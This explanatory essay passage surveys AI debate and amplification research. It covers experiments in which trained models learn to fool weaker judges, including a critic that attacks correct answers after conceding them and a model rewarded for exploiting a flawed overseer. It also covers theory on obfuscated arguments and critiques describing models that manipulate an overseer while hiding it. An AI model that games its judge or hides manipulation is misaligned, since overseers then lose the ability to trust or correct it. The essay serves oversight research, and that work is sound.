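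Bob could explain the fault in the dose calculator within 150 words, but other faults take longer. Suppose one function rounds the patient's weight, another stores the result, and a third uses it for a different patient under rare conditions. If Bob needs 400 words to show how these combine, the judge may not follow a shorter version. Alice then gets full reward despite the fault, and training may make faults of that kind more common. The hospital could reduce the problem by letting Bob submit a test case for a program to run, since a wrong dose on the screen needs little explanation.

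Apart from length, another obstacle is that a critic can recognise a wrong answer and still fail to get the judge to reject it. Kenton and colleagues also held Alice fixed and trained Bob using the true answers. He learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

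### Earlier debate experiments

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran experiments in which debaters helped a judge classify images by revealing selected information. Most later studies used reading tests. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, describes the usual design. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the judge, who hasn't, sees their arguments and verified quotations. The standard comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Debates between people didn't improve judges' accuracy in 2022. They did in 2023, but debates between copies of GPT-4 that year did not. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports that an early attempt to train AI debaters produced no significant gain in the judge's accuracy. In 2024, one group found that judges did better when the AI debaters were more persuasive,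 and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. Results were weaker when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, which suggests that debate had helped partly by giving the judge evidence it couldn't otherwise see.

### A training run in which accuracy rose and the judge got worse

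In 2026, another team trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to debate the harder problems from a well-known set of competition mathematics, with quite different results. In one version, the critic spoke once. In a longer one, Alice replied to the critique and the critic then had the last word.

With a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, Alice's accuracy rose more with a critic than without one, though less than with true answers as the reward. With a copy of Qwen as the judge, the methods' results hardly differed, probably because that judge was nearly perfect from the start and a critic could add little.

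In the longer version, the judge's verdicts got worse in both cases, much faster with Llama. After about 50 training steps, Llama began to reject correct solutions much more often. The critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. It often said in its first turn that the solution looked correct and then attacked it in its last turn, when Alice could no longer reply.

Alice's accuracy kept rising anyway. This is possible because reinforcement learning compares attempts with one another, so if right solutions win 15% of the time and wrong ones 5%, training still favours the right ones. If those rates were 2% and 1%, the difference would be hard to detect amid random variation. This may have happened in the Google DeepMind runs without a word limit.

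The researchers called their results preliminary. For the main comparison, they ran each version only once, with one random seed, and they had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without a critic.

### Picking the best of many answers

A third team tested critics without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. An open-weight Qwen model estimated how likely each solution was to be right, and the researchers imitated training by picking the highest-scoring solutions, a method called best-of-N selection. The experiment cost about $500 per question, so they used only 28 questions in the main tests, which covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

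On the programming questions, picking the judge's favorite solutions lowered accuracy when there was no critic. With a critic, it raised accuracy, and adding a reply helped further. On the formal proofs, a reply made the results worse. Giving Alice more time to think was no substitute for a critic on programming and puzzles, but it worked better than debate on the proofs.

Picking the most damaging critiques, as a stand-in for training Bob, did not clearly improve on using ordinary ones. It seemed to help on five of the ten programming questions, where the better critiques contained a worked example on which the code failed. It hurt on a question where even the strongest critic could not find such an example. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped much more than selecting the harshest. This suggests that a designer could make use of copies of a critic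 simply by running the same critic several times and averaging the judge's scores.

### Which judges benefit from a critic

Elasky and colleagues also did not train their models. The table gives the results for their five pairings on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. They are scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from a critic, in points | Correct verdicts that the judge checked for itself |
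|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65.2% | 14.0 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 12.5% | 14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59.0% | 1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52.0% | −0.2 | 53% |

The gains in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so its size depends partly on the prompt.

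Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. This is valuable for training because accepting a wrong answer trains the proposer to make mistakes, which does more harm than failing to reward a right one.

The last column of the table shows that a critic can make a weak judge less careful. When gpt-oss-20B was given only the proposer's case, it worked through the problem itself in 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic present, it did so in only 31%.

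In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account of the work, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) concluded that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability. The programming results fit this, since the judge that benefited was the one that could solve most problems alone. The level can't be a fixed solve rate, though, because the two logic judges solved far fewer problems and still benefited.

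### Why the results differ

The disagreement probably comes partly from how much room the problems left for improvement. Kenton and colleagues argue that the other training team's problems were too easy for that team's model and judge. They think this is why the team limited each turn to 768 tokens, which made the debaters weaker than necessary. Kenton and colleagues used problems that both Alice and the judge could get wrong.

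The rules for the critic also differed. The Google DeepMind critic could write at most 150 words, and when there was a reply, Alice had the last word. In the longer Qwen debates, the critic could write several hundred words and spoke last. These differences could by themselves explain much of the damage to the Qwen team's judge. The critics that Elasky and colleagues used could agree with a correct answer and still win, so they had less reason to invent faults.

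The results on whether the critic needs training are the hardest to reconcile. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn was no better than none, but in the best-of-N experiment ordinary critiques gave nearly all the benefit. This is probably because training puts more pressure on the critic than selection does. Researchers who pick the best of ten or twenty solutions to each question are choosing among answers the model would already have given, but a model in training can discover a trick on one problem and use it on all the others. It may eventually learn which flaws a fixed critic never mentions, and then only a critic that also learns can respond.

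A smaller test by Kenton and colleagues supports the idea that tricks carry over easily to new problems. They trained on a fifth of the problems and compared the reward on training and test problems. Alice's skill at convincing the judge carried over better than her skill at mathematics did. Alice may be able to exploit the same flaw in a judge on every problem, while each problem needs somewhat different mathematics.

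No team has changed these conditions one at a time. A useful next experiment would be to run the Google DeepMind training twice, once with a fixed critic and once with a critic that learns, while keeping the judge, word limit and amount of compute the same.

### Rewarding a model for fooling the overseer

A training method may look safe only because the model never happened to find a weakness in the overseer. In 2025, researchers tested for this by rewarding a model for finding one. They used a simplified version of Codenames, a party game in which a player gives a one-word clue to guide a partner to six good words and away from four bad ones. The partner was a fixed program that guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue. The true score was the number of good words the partner guessed before reaching a bad one.

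The overseers were programs with deliberate flaws. A negligent one ignored two of the four bad words, so it gave high scores to clues that pointed to them. A biased one considered those two words but halved their similarity to the clue.

The researchers added a bonus to the model's reward. The more the flawed overseer's score exceeded a flawless overseer's, the bigger the bonus was. If the two scores agreed, the model got no bonus, so it had nothing to gain from giving bad clues that the flawed overseer could recognise as bad.

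| How the overseer scores a clue | Overseer | True score without the bonus | True score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Flawless | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Alone | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Alone | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| With a critic's objections | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| With a critic's objections | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 |

When the negligent overseer worked alone, the bonus cut the true score by more than a third, but the overseer's own score fell only from 4.22 to 4.00. When a critic named the bad words that a clue might lead to, the overseer no longer had to look for them, and the bonus had little effect.

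A critic could not correct the biased overseer in the same way, because the overseer judged each objection with the same bias. Critics can point out something an overseer has overlooked, but they may not be able to correct a false belief such as the pharmacist's mistake about the vials. Even with this overseer, the true score fell much less with a critic than without one, though this may be partly because the model had learned less when training ended.

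The critic in this game could only claim that one word would come before another, so it could not benefit from capital letters or invented quotations. The researchers also didn't reward it for misleading. A developer could apply the same test to written debates, and it would be worth rewarding both players for fooling the judge, since critics have proved at least as good at this as proposers.

### What to measure during training

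A developer who trains a model this way needs some problems with known answers, even if most training tasks have none. The developer should use these problems to measure regularly how often Alice is right, how many of her wrong answers the judge accepts and how many of her right answers it rejects. The judge's overall accuracy can stay the same while its errors shift from one kind to the other. For tasks without clear answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of the training, in place of known answers.

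The problems should go to the current version of Alice each time, because a judge may do well on a fixed set of old solutions and still accept the wrong answers that Alice has since learned to write. At the hospital, pharmacists could label 100 faulty solutions early in training and another 100 later. If the judge accepted 10 of the first group and 25 of the second, the difference would probably not be due to chance.

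Several other signs cost little to monitor:

- Alice's reward rises while her accuracy stands still or falls, which suggests that she is fooling the judge.
- Her solutions mention the judge, speak for other participants or declare the problem faulty.
- Bob wins more often while Alice's accuracy is steady, and more of her right answers lose.
- Bob almost never concedes, writes up to the word limit, or quotes lines that do not appear in the solution. A simple program can check the quotations.
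- The judge's explanations become shorter, or repeat what one side said without checking it.

A steady split of wins between Alice and Bob isn't reassuring by itself, since both may be getting better at misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues had each player face slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The results suggested that Bob stopped improving about 25% of the way through training and Alice about 40% of the way through. If Bob's results improved again late in training but the judge's verdicts did not, a developer should read his critiques.

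The developer should also save copies of the model during training. If the judge starts to accept more faulty dose calculations, the hospital can return to the last copy saved before that and fix the judge or the rules before training further.

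## Whether disputes end in the right verdict

Training a proposer against a critic makes it more accurate only if the correct side tends to win disputes. Debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues proved a version of this for players with unlimited computing power. Much of the later theory is about what changes when computing power is limited, as it is for real players.

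In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could prevent a verdict by returning to the same question forever. Their remedy was to deduct a small part of a debater's score each time that debater chose to go deeper, and to end the debate when neither would accept the deduction.

Agreement is also fairly easy to get, but it is much harder to establish whether the answer is correct. The AI consultants in Jiang and colleagues' experiment nearly always agreed, often on a wrong answer.

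### What the 2018 theorem shows

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They then worked out which questions such a judge could decide with help from debaters of unlimited ability.

Without help, the judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If Alice supplies a solution, the judge can also decide questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If Bob may reply, the judge can decide whether some plan works whatever goes wrong. Alice proposes the plan, Bob names the worst thing that could happen to it, and the judge checks that one combination. With each further round, the judge can decide more complicated questions. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions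 a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is which side wins a turn-limited game of Go if both play perfectly.

If a debate has ten turns and ten possible statements at each turn, there are ten billion possible debates, and the judge hears only one. That one is informative because either player would have made a different statement if doing so would have led to a win.

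Debaters can narrow a dispute about a simulation to a single step, just as they narrowed the tree count to a single hill. For example, in a simulation of a patient on a drug pump, the body clears half of the drug in the blood each hour, and the pump then adds 16 milligrams. If the blood starts with none of the drug, it contains 31.875 milligrams after eight hours, but Alice claims 36.

1. Alice has to state the amount at hour 4. She says 30, which is true, so Bob disputes the second half.
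2. She says that the amount at hour 6 is 48. That would indeed lead to 36 at hour 8, so Bob disputes hours 4 to 6.
3. She says that the amount at hour 5 is 31, which is true. Bob disputes the single hour that remains.
4. The judge works out that half of 31 plus 16 is 31.5, not 48, and Alice loses.

If Alice had lied about hour 4 instead, Bob would have continued the dispute in the first half. A simulation of a million hours would take about 20 rounds, and the judge would still check only one hour. However, Bob has to know the correct amount at every midpoint. He can calculate it for eight hours, but the theorem also covers simulations far too long for any real computer to run.

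The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Both players always find the best statement, however much computation that takes.
- Each player cares only about winning, and one player's gain is the other's loss.
- The judge follows a fixed procedure and makes no mistakes.
- The question has a definite answer, and the players can't falsify the evidence they reveal.

Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano extended the result to an even larger class of problems by letting debaters question saved copies of each other. A copy has no information about which part of the argument is in dispute, so a dishonest debater has more trouble keeping its answers consistent. This extension also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

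### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob could trace Alice's lie about the pump because he could calculate the true amounts. But Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, in which the honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but neither side can find the faulty step.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal either factor. Someone who wants to argue that it is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that no range contains one. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to work, since a judge could learn that factors are hard to find. They were more worried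 by their physics debates, where they could build obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones.

The same thing could happen at the hospital. Suppose Alice defends a faulty rewrite of the dose calculator with 1,000 statements about the code, exactly one of which is false. Bob has seen thousands of rewrites and rightly recognises this one as unsafe, but he doesn't know which statement is wrong, and neither does Alice. Checking a statement takes a day, and there is time to check only 20.

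There is a 98% chance that all 20 will turn out to be true. If the pharmacist first thought Alice and Bob were equally likely to be right, she now gives Bob a 49.5% chance. She has learned almost nothing, because a sound argument would have passed the same checks. If she rules for Alice whenever Bob can't find the flaw, she will install faulty code, but if she rules for Bob, any critic can block sound code by insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere.

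Alice can build such an argument without knowing where the mistake is. She picks a supporting claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She then defends that claim in the same way, and so on.

Banning long arguments would also exclude honest ones. Two honest arguments from the physics debates each had about 30 statements before they were half written. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single statement to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

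They concluded that people can trust a debate between limited players only when the argument is small enough for the players to find a flaw by searching at random, or when it would take many flaws to make the conclusion false. They believed that many important decisions fit neither case. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to write an argument for it that a layperson could check.

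### Writing out every step

One reply is to make Alice write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads it and names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest player can then win with work that grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

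If each of the 1,000 statements about the dose calculator breaks down into 1,000 small steps, Bob has a million steps to read, which is feasible for an AI system. He will find the false one as long as he can predict how the pharmacist would judge each step.

The 2023 paper also allows for human verdicts that vary. Alice might say there is a 75% chance that a reviewer would find a serious flaw in a study. If Bob objects, the judge asks many reviewers, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of reviewers doesn't depend on the length of the argument. But with the paper's constants it is about 20 million, even if the final result is no more sensitive than a single verdict. The proof shows how the number of judgments needed grows, but a practical version would need far fewer.

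The method also requires that Alice can write such an argument, which excludes anything she knows only from experience. A calculation that is short for an AI system may become impossibly long once broken into steps that a person can judge.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) showed that some calculations that depend on human judgments don't need an opponent. The method works if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the judgments were wrong, or if the judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern. Human judgments seem unlikely to follow such a pattern.

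### Letting the critic give odds

Although Bob couldn't find the false statement about the dose calculator, he did know that each statement had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the false one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a debate in which he can win with this kind of knowledge. It works roughly as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the claim in dispute is true.
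2. Alice splits the claim into a few sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They then split that sub-claim in the same way.
4. At the lowest level, a human judges the sub-claim. If Alice named the right direction, she gains the difference between Bob's probability and the verdict. If not, she loses it.

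Alice can also earn points before the dispute reaches its lowest level if Bob's probability for a claim doesn't match his probabilities for its parts. The stakes rise at each level down, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late gains more than she lost earlier.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob says each is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks one and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, so she gains nothing on average. To do better, she has to find the flaw in Bob's numbers, which she can't do without knowing which sub-claim is false.

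But a dishonest Bob can use the same numbers against a sound argument. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs all of them. Bob says the conclusion is certainly false and each sub-claim is 90% likely to be true. These numbers are consistent because they fit a case where exactly one sub-claim is false. Bob is completely wrong about the conclusion, but he is off by only 0.1 on whichever sub-claim Alice picks.

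The guarantee for honest arguments therefore requires stability. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of every sub-claim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. When a conclusion needs all ten of its sub-claims, ρ is 10. If the conclusion is that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do, 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to reverse it. Bob would have to lower the probability of each of the 66 by about 26 percentage points, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 supported the drug, one wrong study would be enough to reverse the conclusion, and ρ would be 50.

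Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, in a debate with d levels of splitting, an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer every sub-question earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points, whatever Bob does. They also proved that if Alice sometimes gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that limits her average to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she gets right. With ρ = 4 and three levels, always being right earns about 0.0039 points per question, while being right 90% of the time earns at most about 0.0035. Training has to detect this small difference. The original proof contained an error, which the paper's July 2026 version fixes by changing the definition of stability.

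The method rejects sound arguments that aren't stable, including many mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check those proofs instead. The guarantee applies to average scores over many questions, so the verdict on any one question may be wrong.

It may also be hard to train a good Bob. The proof constructs his strategy using the true answers, which nobody has during real training. His strategy also depends on Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Finally, Bob's work grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims at each split. One factor in the paper's limit on his work rises from 512 for three sub-claims to more than a billion for ten.

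### Picking sub-claims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that removes some of these limits. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion depends too delicately on the sub-claims, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one at random, using odds calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

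If Alice falsely concludes that most of the 99 studies support the drug and says that 66 of them do, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he finds a false one about a quarter of the time. If the argument has three levels of this kind, he picks a false claim at every level in at least about one debate in 64. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that she lied. The judge would need 191 debates to have a 95% chance of catching her. That is a lot, but the full argument has about 970,000 statements at the lowest level.

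This guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no method that learns about human judgment only by asking for verdicts can do much better on the same argument. The number of verdicts has to grow as ρ^d. If 50 of 99 sub-claims supported the conclusion at each of three levels, ρ^d would be 125,000.

Bob has to know how the sub-claims fit together, but not which one is false. The protocol avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments by accepting only arguments in which a false conclusion requires many false sub-claims, or false ones where Bob is likely to check. However, the guarantee doesn't use Bob's ability to find flaws, which was the original reason for having a critic. Whether a protocol can use that ability to go further is still an open question.

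The hospital could make its argument more stable by adding the separate dose-limiting program suggested earlier. If the dose calculator has 20 branches and a fault in any of them can cause a tenfold overdose, ρ is 20. With the limiter added, a tenfold overdose requires both a faulty branch and a faulty limiter, so ρ falls to 1 and Bob can check the limiter every time.

### Accepting only on passed checks

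A person may have only one AI model to question and no critic. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) works out when such a conversation can justify accepting the model's claim. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier, who asks questions and checks the replies. Here the model is the prover and the person is the verifier.

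A passed check counts as evidence only if a false claim would have a known chance of failing it, whatever the model outputs. Nothing else counts, including the model's explanations, however convincing they are. Any failed check ends the review with a rejection.

Their main example is a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once. The organiser lists the requirements before the conversation and picks one at random for each check. If the schedule has a conflict, a correct check finds it at least 1% of the time. If the organiser does 90% of checks correctly, a faulty schedule has at most a 99.1% chance (1 − 0.9 × 0.01) of passing each check. To keep the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. If only one question in five is random and the rest follow up on the conversation, the number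 rises to 1,663.

More checks also give a sound schedule more chances to fail. If any mistake by the organiser can cause a rejection, a sound schedule has practically no chance of passing all 332 checks. Going through the list once would be better.

Small checks work well when each has a good chance of exposing an error. One way to check the product of two large tables of numbers is to multiply everything by a random column of zeros and ones, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compared five such checks with one complete multiplication, using assumed human error rates. The five checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91.1% of the time. For the complete multiplication, the figures are 6.2% and 93.8%, so only the small checks meet a 5% limit on wrong acceptances. If the complete multiplication were half as demanding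 as assumed, it would meet the limit too.

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one AI model questioned another without such checks. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted without change 101 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 151 correct first answers (67%) and 7 of its 47 wrong ones (15%). On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Accepted answers were therefore much more likely to be right than the rest on the first test, but not on the second. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to ask useful questions on the harder exam.

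The theory doesn't cover where good checks come from. For most claims, nobody knows how likely a given question is to expose the claim if it is false. The person also has to stay reliable when the model words its answers to make checking harder, and nobody has measured whether real people do.

### How an arbiter's errors spread

In the debate theorems, an answer counts as correct if it follows from the human's verdicts on the smallest pieces, so the theorems don't protect against wrong verdicts. The damage these do depends on how well people can judge the pieces and on whether their errors are random or consistent.

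Suppose an argument has 27 steps, all correct and all needed for the conclusion, and the pharmacist wrongly rejects a step 10% of the time. Her errors might be random, so she could judge the same step differently next time, or each step might have a 10% chance of being one she always gets wrong. The table shows how often she rejects the whole argument.

| Her errors | She judges every step once | She judges every step nine times and takes the majority | Bob picks one step and she judges it nine times |
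|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94% | 2.4% | 0.09% |
| Always on the same steps | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Debate works very well against random errors, because only one step reaches her and she can judge it several times. It doesn't help against consistent errors if Bob knows which steps she gets wrong, and he can learn this in training. If a trusted program picked the step at random instead, she would wrongly reject the argument only 10% of the time, but a random pick would be less likely to find a real flaw.

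Stable arguments tolerate scattered errors better than errors in the same direction. In the example where 66 of 99 studies support a drug, suppose the pharmacist misjudges an average of 17 studies at random. Some of her errors cancel out, so she reaches the wrong majority only about 0.2% of the time. If she instead misjudges 17 supporting studies because she distrusts all research from small hospitals, she reaches the wrong majority every time.

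Small consistent errors can also add up over a long argument. Suppose a process has 100 steps that each work 99% of the time, so the whole process works 37% of the time. If the pharmacist rates every step one percentage point too high, she will conclude that the process always works. If she rates every step one point too low, she will conclude that it works 13% of the time. But if she is equally likely to be a point too high or too low at each step, her answer will typically be between 33% and 40%.

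Brown-Cohen and colleagues dealt with this in 2023 by limiting how strongly the result may depend on small changes in the verdicts. They did not settle what happens when a judge is consistently wrong about some questions. Asking the pharmacist to judge the same step twice would reveal her random errors, but finding her consistent errors would require testing her on steps with known answers.

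## What copies of a limited overseer cannot judge

The overseer's verdicts on small pieces of an argument are a poor standard of truth if the task can't be split into pieces that one person can judge, or if she would misjudge the pieces however long she thought. Four critics of amplification, three in 2018 and one in 2022, argued that important tasks have one or both of these problems.

### A day at a time

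Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, set out his objections to amplification in 2018, and Christiano answered them one by one. The central objection has four steps:

1. Each copy works for at most a day. Developers need many recorded examples to train a model that imitates a person, and they couldn't collect enough if each example took a month.
2. Some ideas take longer than that to understand. Yudkowsky's example is Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. His imagined copy knows arithmetic in the morning and algebra by evening, but the method takes calculus, and he knew of no everyday comparison that would let someone without calculus use it in a design.
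3. A huge group of copies might still arrive at the method by following rules that none of them understands, just as people with pencils could carry out a computer program.
4. A copy's good intentions guide only what it understands. If nobody in the group understands the method, nobody can tell whether the group is using it for good or for harm.

Yudkowsky compared the copies to the person in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, who answers messages in Chinese by following written rules without understanding the language. If the room orders a meal, the person inside cannot ask for a favourite dish.

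Notes from earlier copies help only up to a point. If an idea takes thirty days to learn, a copy that has one day to work must absorb thirty days of study from those notes and still have time to add something.

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He thought the danger came from a process inside the system that searches hard for results nobody wants. His plan was to start with agents too weak to do this, combine them in ways that add ability without starting such a search, and repeat. He also accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected even people with little time to converge on good enough answers eventually. He thought the real disagreement was whether mental work can be split up, and he hoped to settle it by testing simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results.

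Another reply is that distillation lets later copies start the day knowing more than earlier ones did. A copy that already knows calculus can spend its day on the next idea. But the pharmacist isn't taught this way, and she still has to judge what these models propose, with help only from other models that know things she doesn't.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that it is easier to check that a proposal does what someone asked than to check that it does nothing else. Anyone can test whether a program solves Rubik's Cubes, but the program might also use the computer's memory chips to send out phone signals. Christiano wanted a smarter overseer to examine how the model had arrived at the program, and separate methods to search for situations in which the model would behave badly. He considered both hard, and said that if either proved impossible he would be largely convinced that his approach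 was doomed.

### Good behaviour at one level of power

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that an agent may behave well only because it can't do much. A spam filter, for example, serves its users as long as it has no influence over which messages people send. Amplification might well ensure that each new model behaves as safely as the old one on the same tasks, with the same range of actions. But developers build the new model for harder tasks and give it more freedom, and the old model's good behaviour is weak evidence of how the new one will behave in those conditions.

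One reader illustrated this with an AI that uses ten times as much electricity after each round of improvement. It starts at one watt, so nobody has reason to object in the early rounds, but after ten rounds it uses 10 gigawatts.

Armstrong thought a bias shared by the models could be enough for the overseer to lose control, even if none of them conspired against her. A person in charge of very capable models depends on them to summarise the options and predict the consequences, and the way they word a summary can determine what she chooses.

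The pharmacist's own habits can make this worse. Suppose she asks ten copies for a plan and stops as soon as she sees one she likes. Distillation then rewards whatever produces a likeable plan fastest, and after a few rounds the models may be very good at producing plans she likes. If she looks for signs of manipulation, training favours models that show none, whether they are honest or hide their manipulation well.

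The best reply to Armstrong is probably Wei Dai's point that Christiano wanted corrigible models, which leave the user in control. A model with slightly wrong values might resist correction, but a corrigible model would probably resist only if its error were much larger. Dai added that this advantage might be illusory.

Christiano also told Armstrong that he meant "aligned" to describe a model that behaves well and judges its successor in a way that preserves this, so that the successor will judge the next model the same way. Armstrong accepted that this definition makes the chain of reasoning valid, but he doubted that anyone could find a property strong enough to be passed on this way and still simpler than a full account of what people want.

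The risk of failure also grows with the number of rounds. If each round has a 99.9% chance of preserving good behaviour, the chance that every round succeeds is about 90% for 100 rounds but only 37% for 1,000. Smaller improvements make each new model easier to judge, but more rounds are then needed to reach the same ability.

Recent experiments with teams of AI agents support the general worry. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested single agents and teams built from the same model on twelve tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics, partly because single agents refused more often. After the researchers removed the refusals from the consultancy tasks, single agents still scored 2.27 points higher on a seven-point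 ethics scale. One of the other tasks was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. Teams wrote the cheapest programs, which also missed the most cases.

Agents assigned a narrow part of the work tended to forget the ethical limits on the work as a whole. If one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it. Adding reviewers in a straightforward way did not fix these problems.

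These teams were trying to please a client, whereas Christiano's copies would be trying to find flaws. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also points out that such studies don't show that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. But nobody will have perfectly aligned agents to start from, so the result is still a warning for anyone who plans to combine agents.

*Artificial Organisations* (2026) takes the opposite view, that a well-designed group can be more reliable than its members. In its system, the software, rather than instructions, ensures that the agents that verify and evaluate work have access to different information. The evidence comes from 474 small writing and curation projects. Keeping checkers apart may well help them catch errors in small pieces of work. At the hospital, at least one checker would still have to see the whole request, or a limit that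 applies to the whole could be lost, as it was in the consultancy teams.

### People who lack the context

In a 2022 post that he described as deliberately one-sided, alignment researcher John Wentworth argued against splitting up hard problems. He claimed that people are bad at dividing mental work even when everyone wants the same result. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but an owner who also knew the law would usually get a better contract. People haven't closed this gap despite having had centuries and plenty of money to do so.

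A reader with experience of engineering teams agreed. Ten engineers can design a better device than one can, but only because they constantly explain things to each other until each understands much of the project. They need that shared understanding because the best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes to change the software. The reader expected that a hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each would fail completely.

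Wentworth's main experimental evidence came from Ought, a research organisation that tested ways of dividing mental work. In late 2018, 103 programmers took turns at mathematical programming problems. Each worked for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. They started 40 problems and solved four. One problem went through 41 people, and a mistake in a single line of code survived to the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes.

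The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The programmers spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so many problems got little more time than that person would have taken. The programmers had no practice and no agreed method. Each also built on everything that came before, whereas Christiano's copies would answer separate questions. On one problem, the programmers did build quickly on each other's work and reached the answer.

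Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, had predicted before anyone played that ten minutes would be too short. For one problem, he expected the relay to take more than 50 times as long as he would take alone. But he was more hopeful than Wentworth about copies of an AI model. They would have less office politics, and developers would have to design a good way of working together only once, because every copy could use it. There could also be far more copies than any human organisation has staff. If each question were split into two subquestions at each of 100 levels, training would approximate a group of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰.

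Wentworth accepted the point about a shared method, but thought people should be testing it now if so much depended on it. He was unimpressed by the number of copies, since human organisations seem to get worse as they grow.

Dai disagreed with Wentworth about what makes organisations inefficient. Economic theories usually blame conflicting interests, which copies of one person would mostly lack. Wentworth replied that people with the same goal still have trouble knowing what matters to each other. Another participant described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic where the housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules. They saved most of that time by charging each person a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. Copies might need something similar, and Christiano's wagers could provide part of it by showing which disputes deserve attention.

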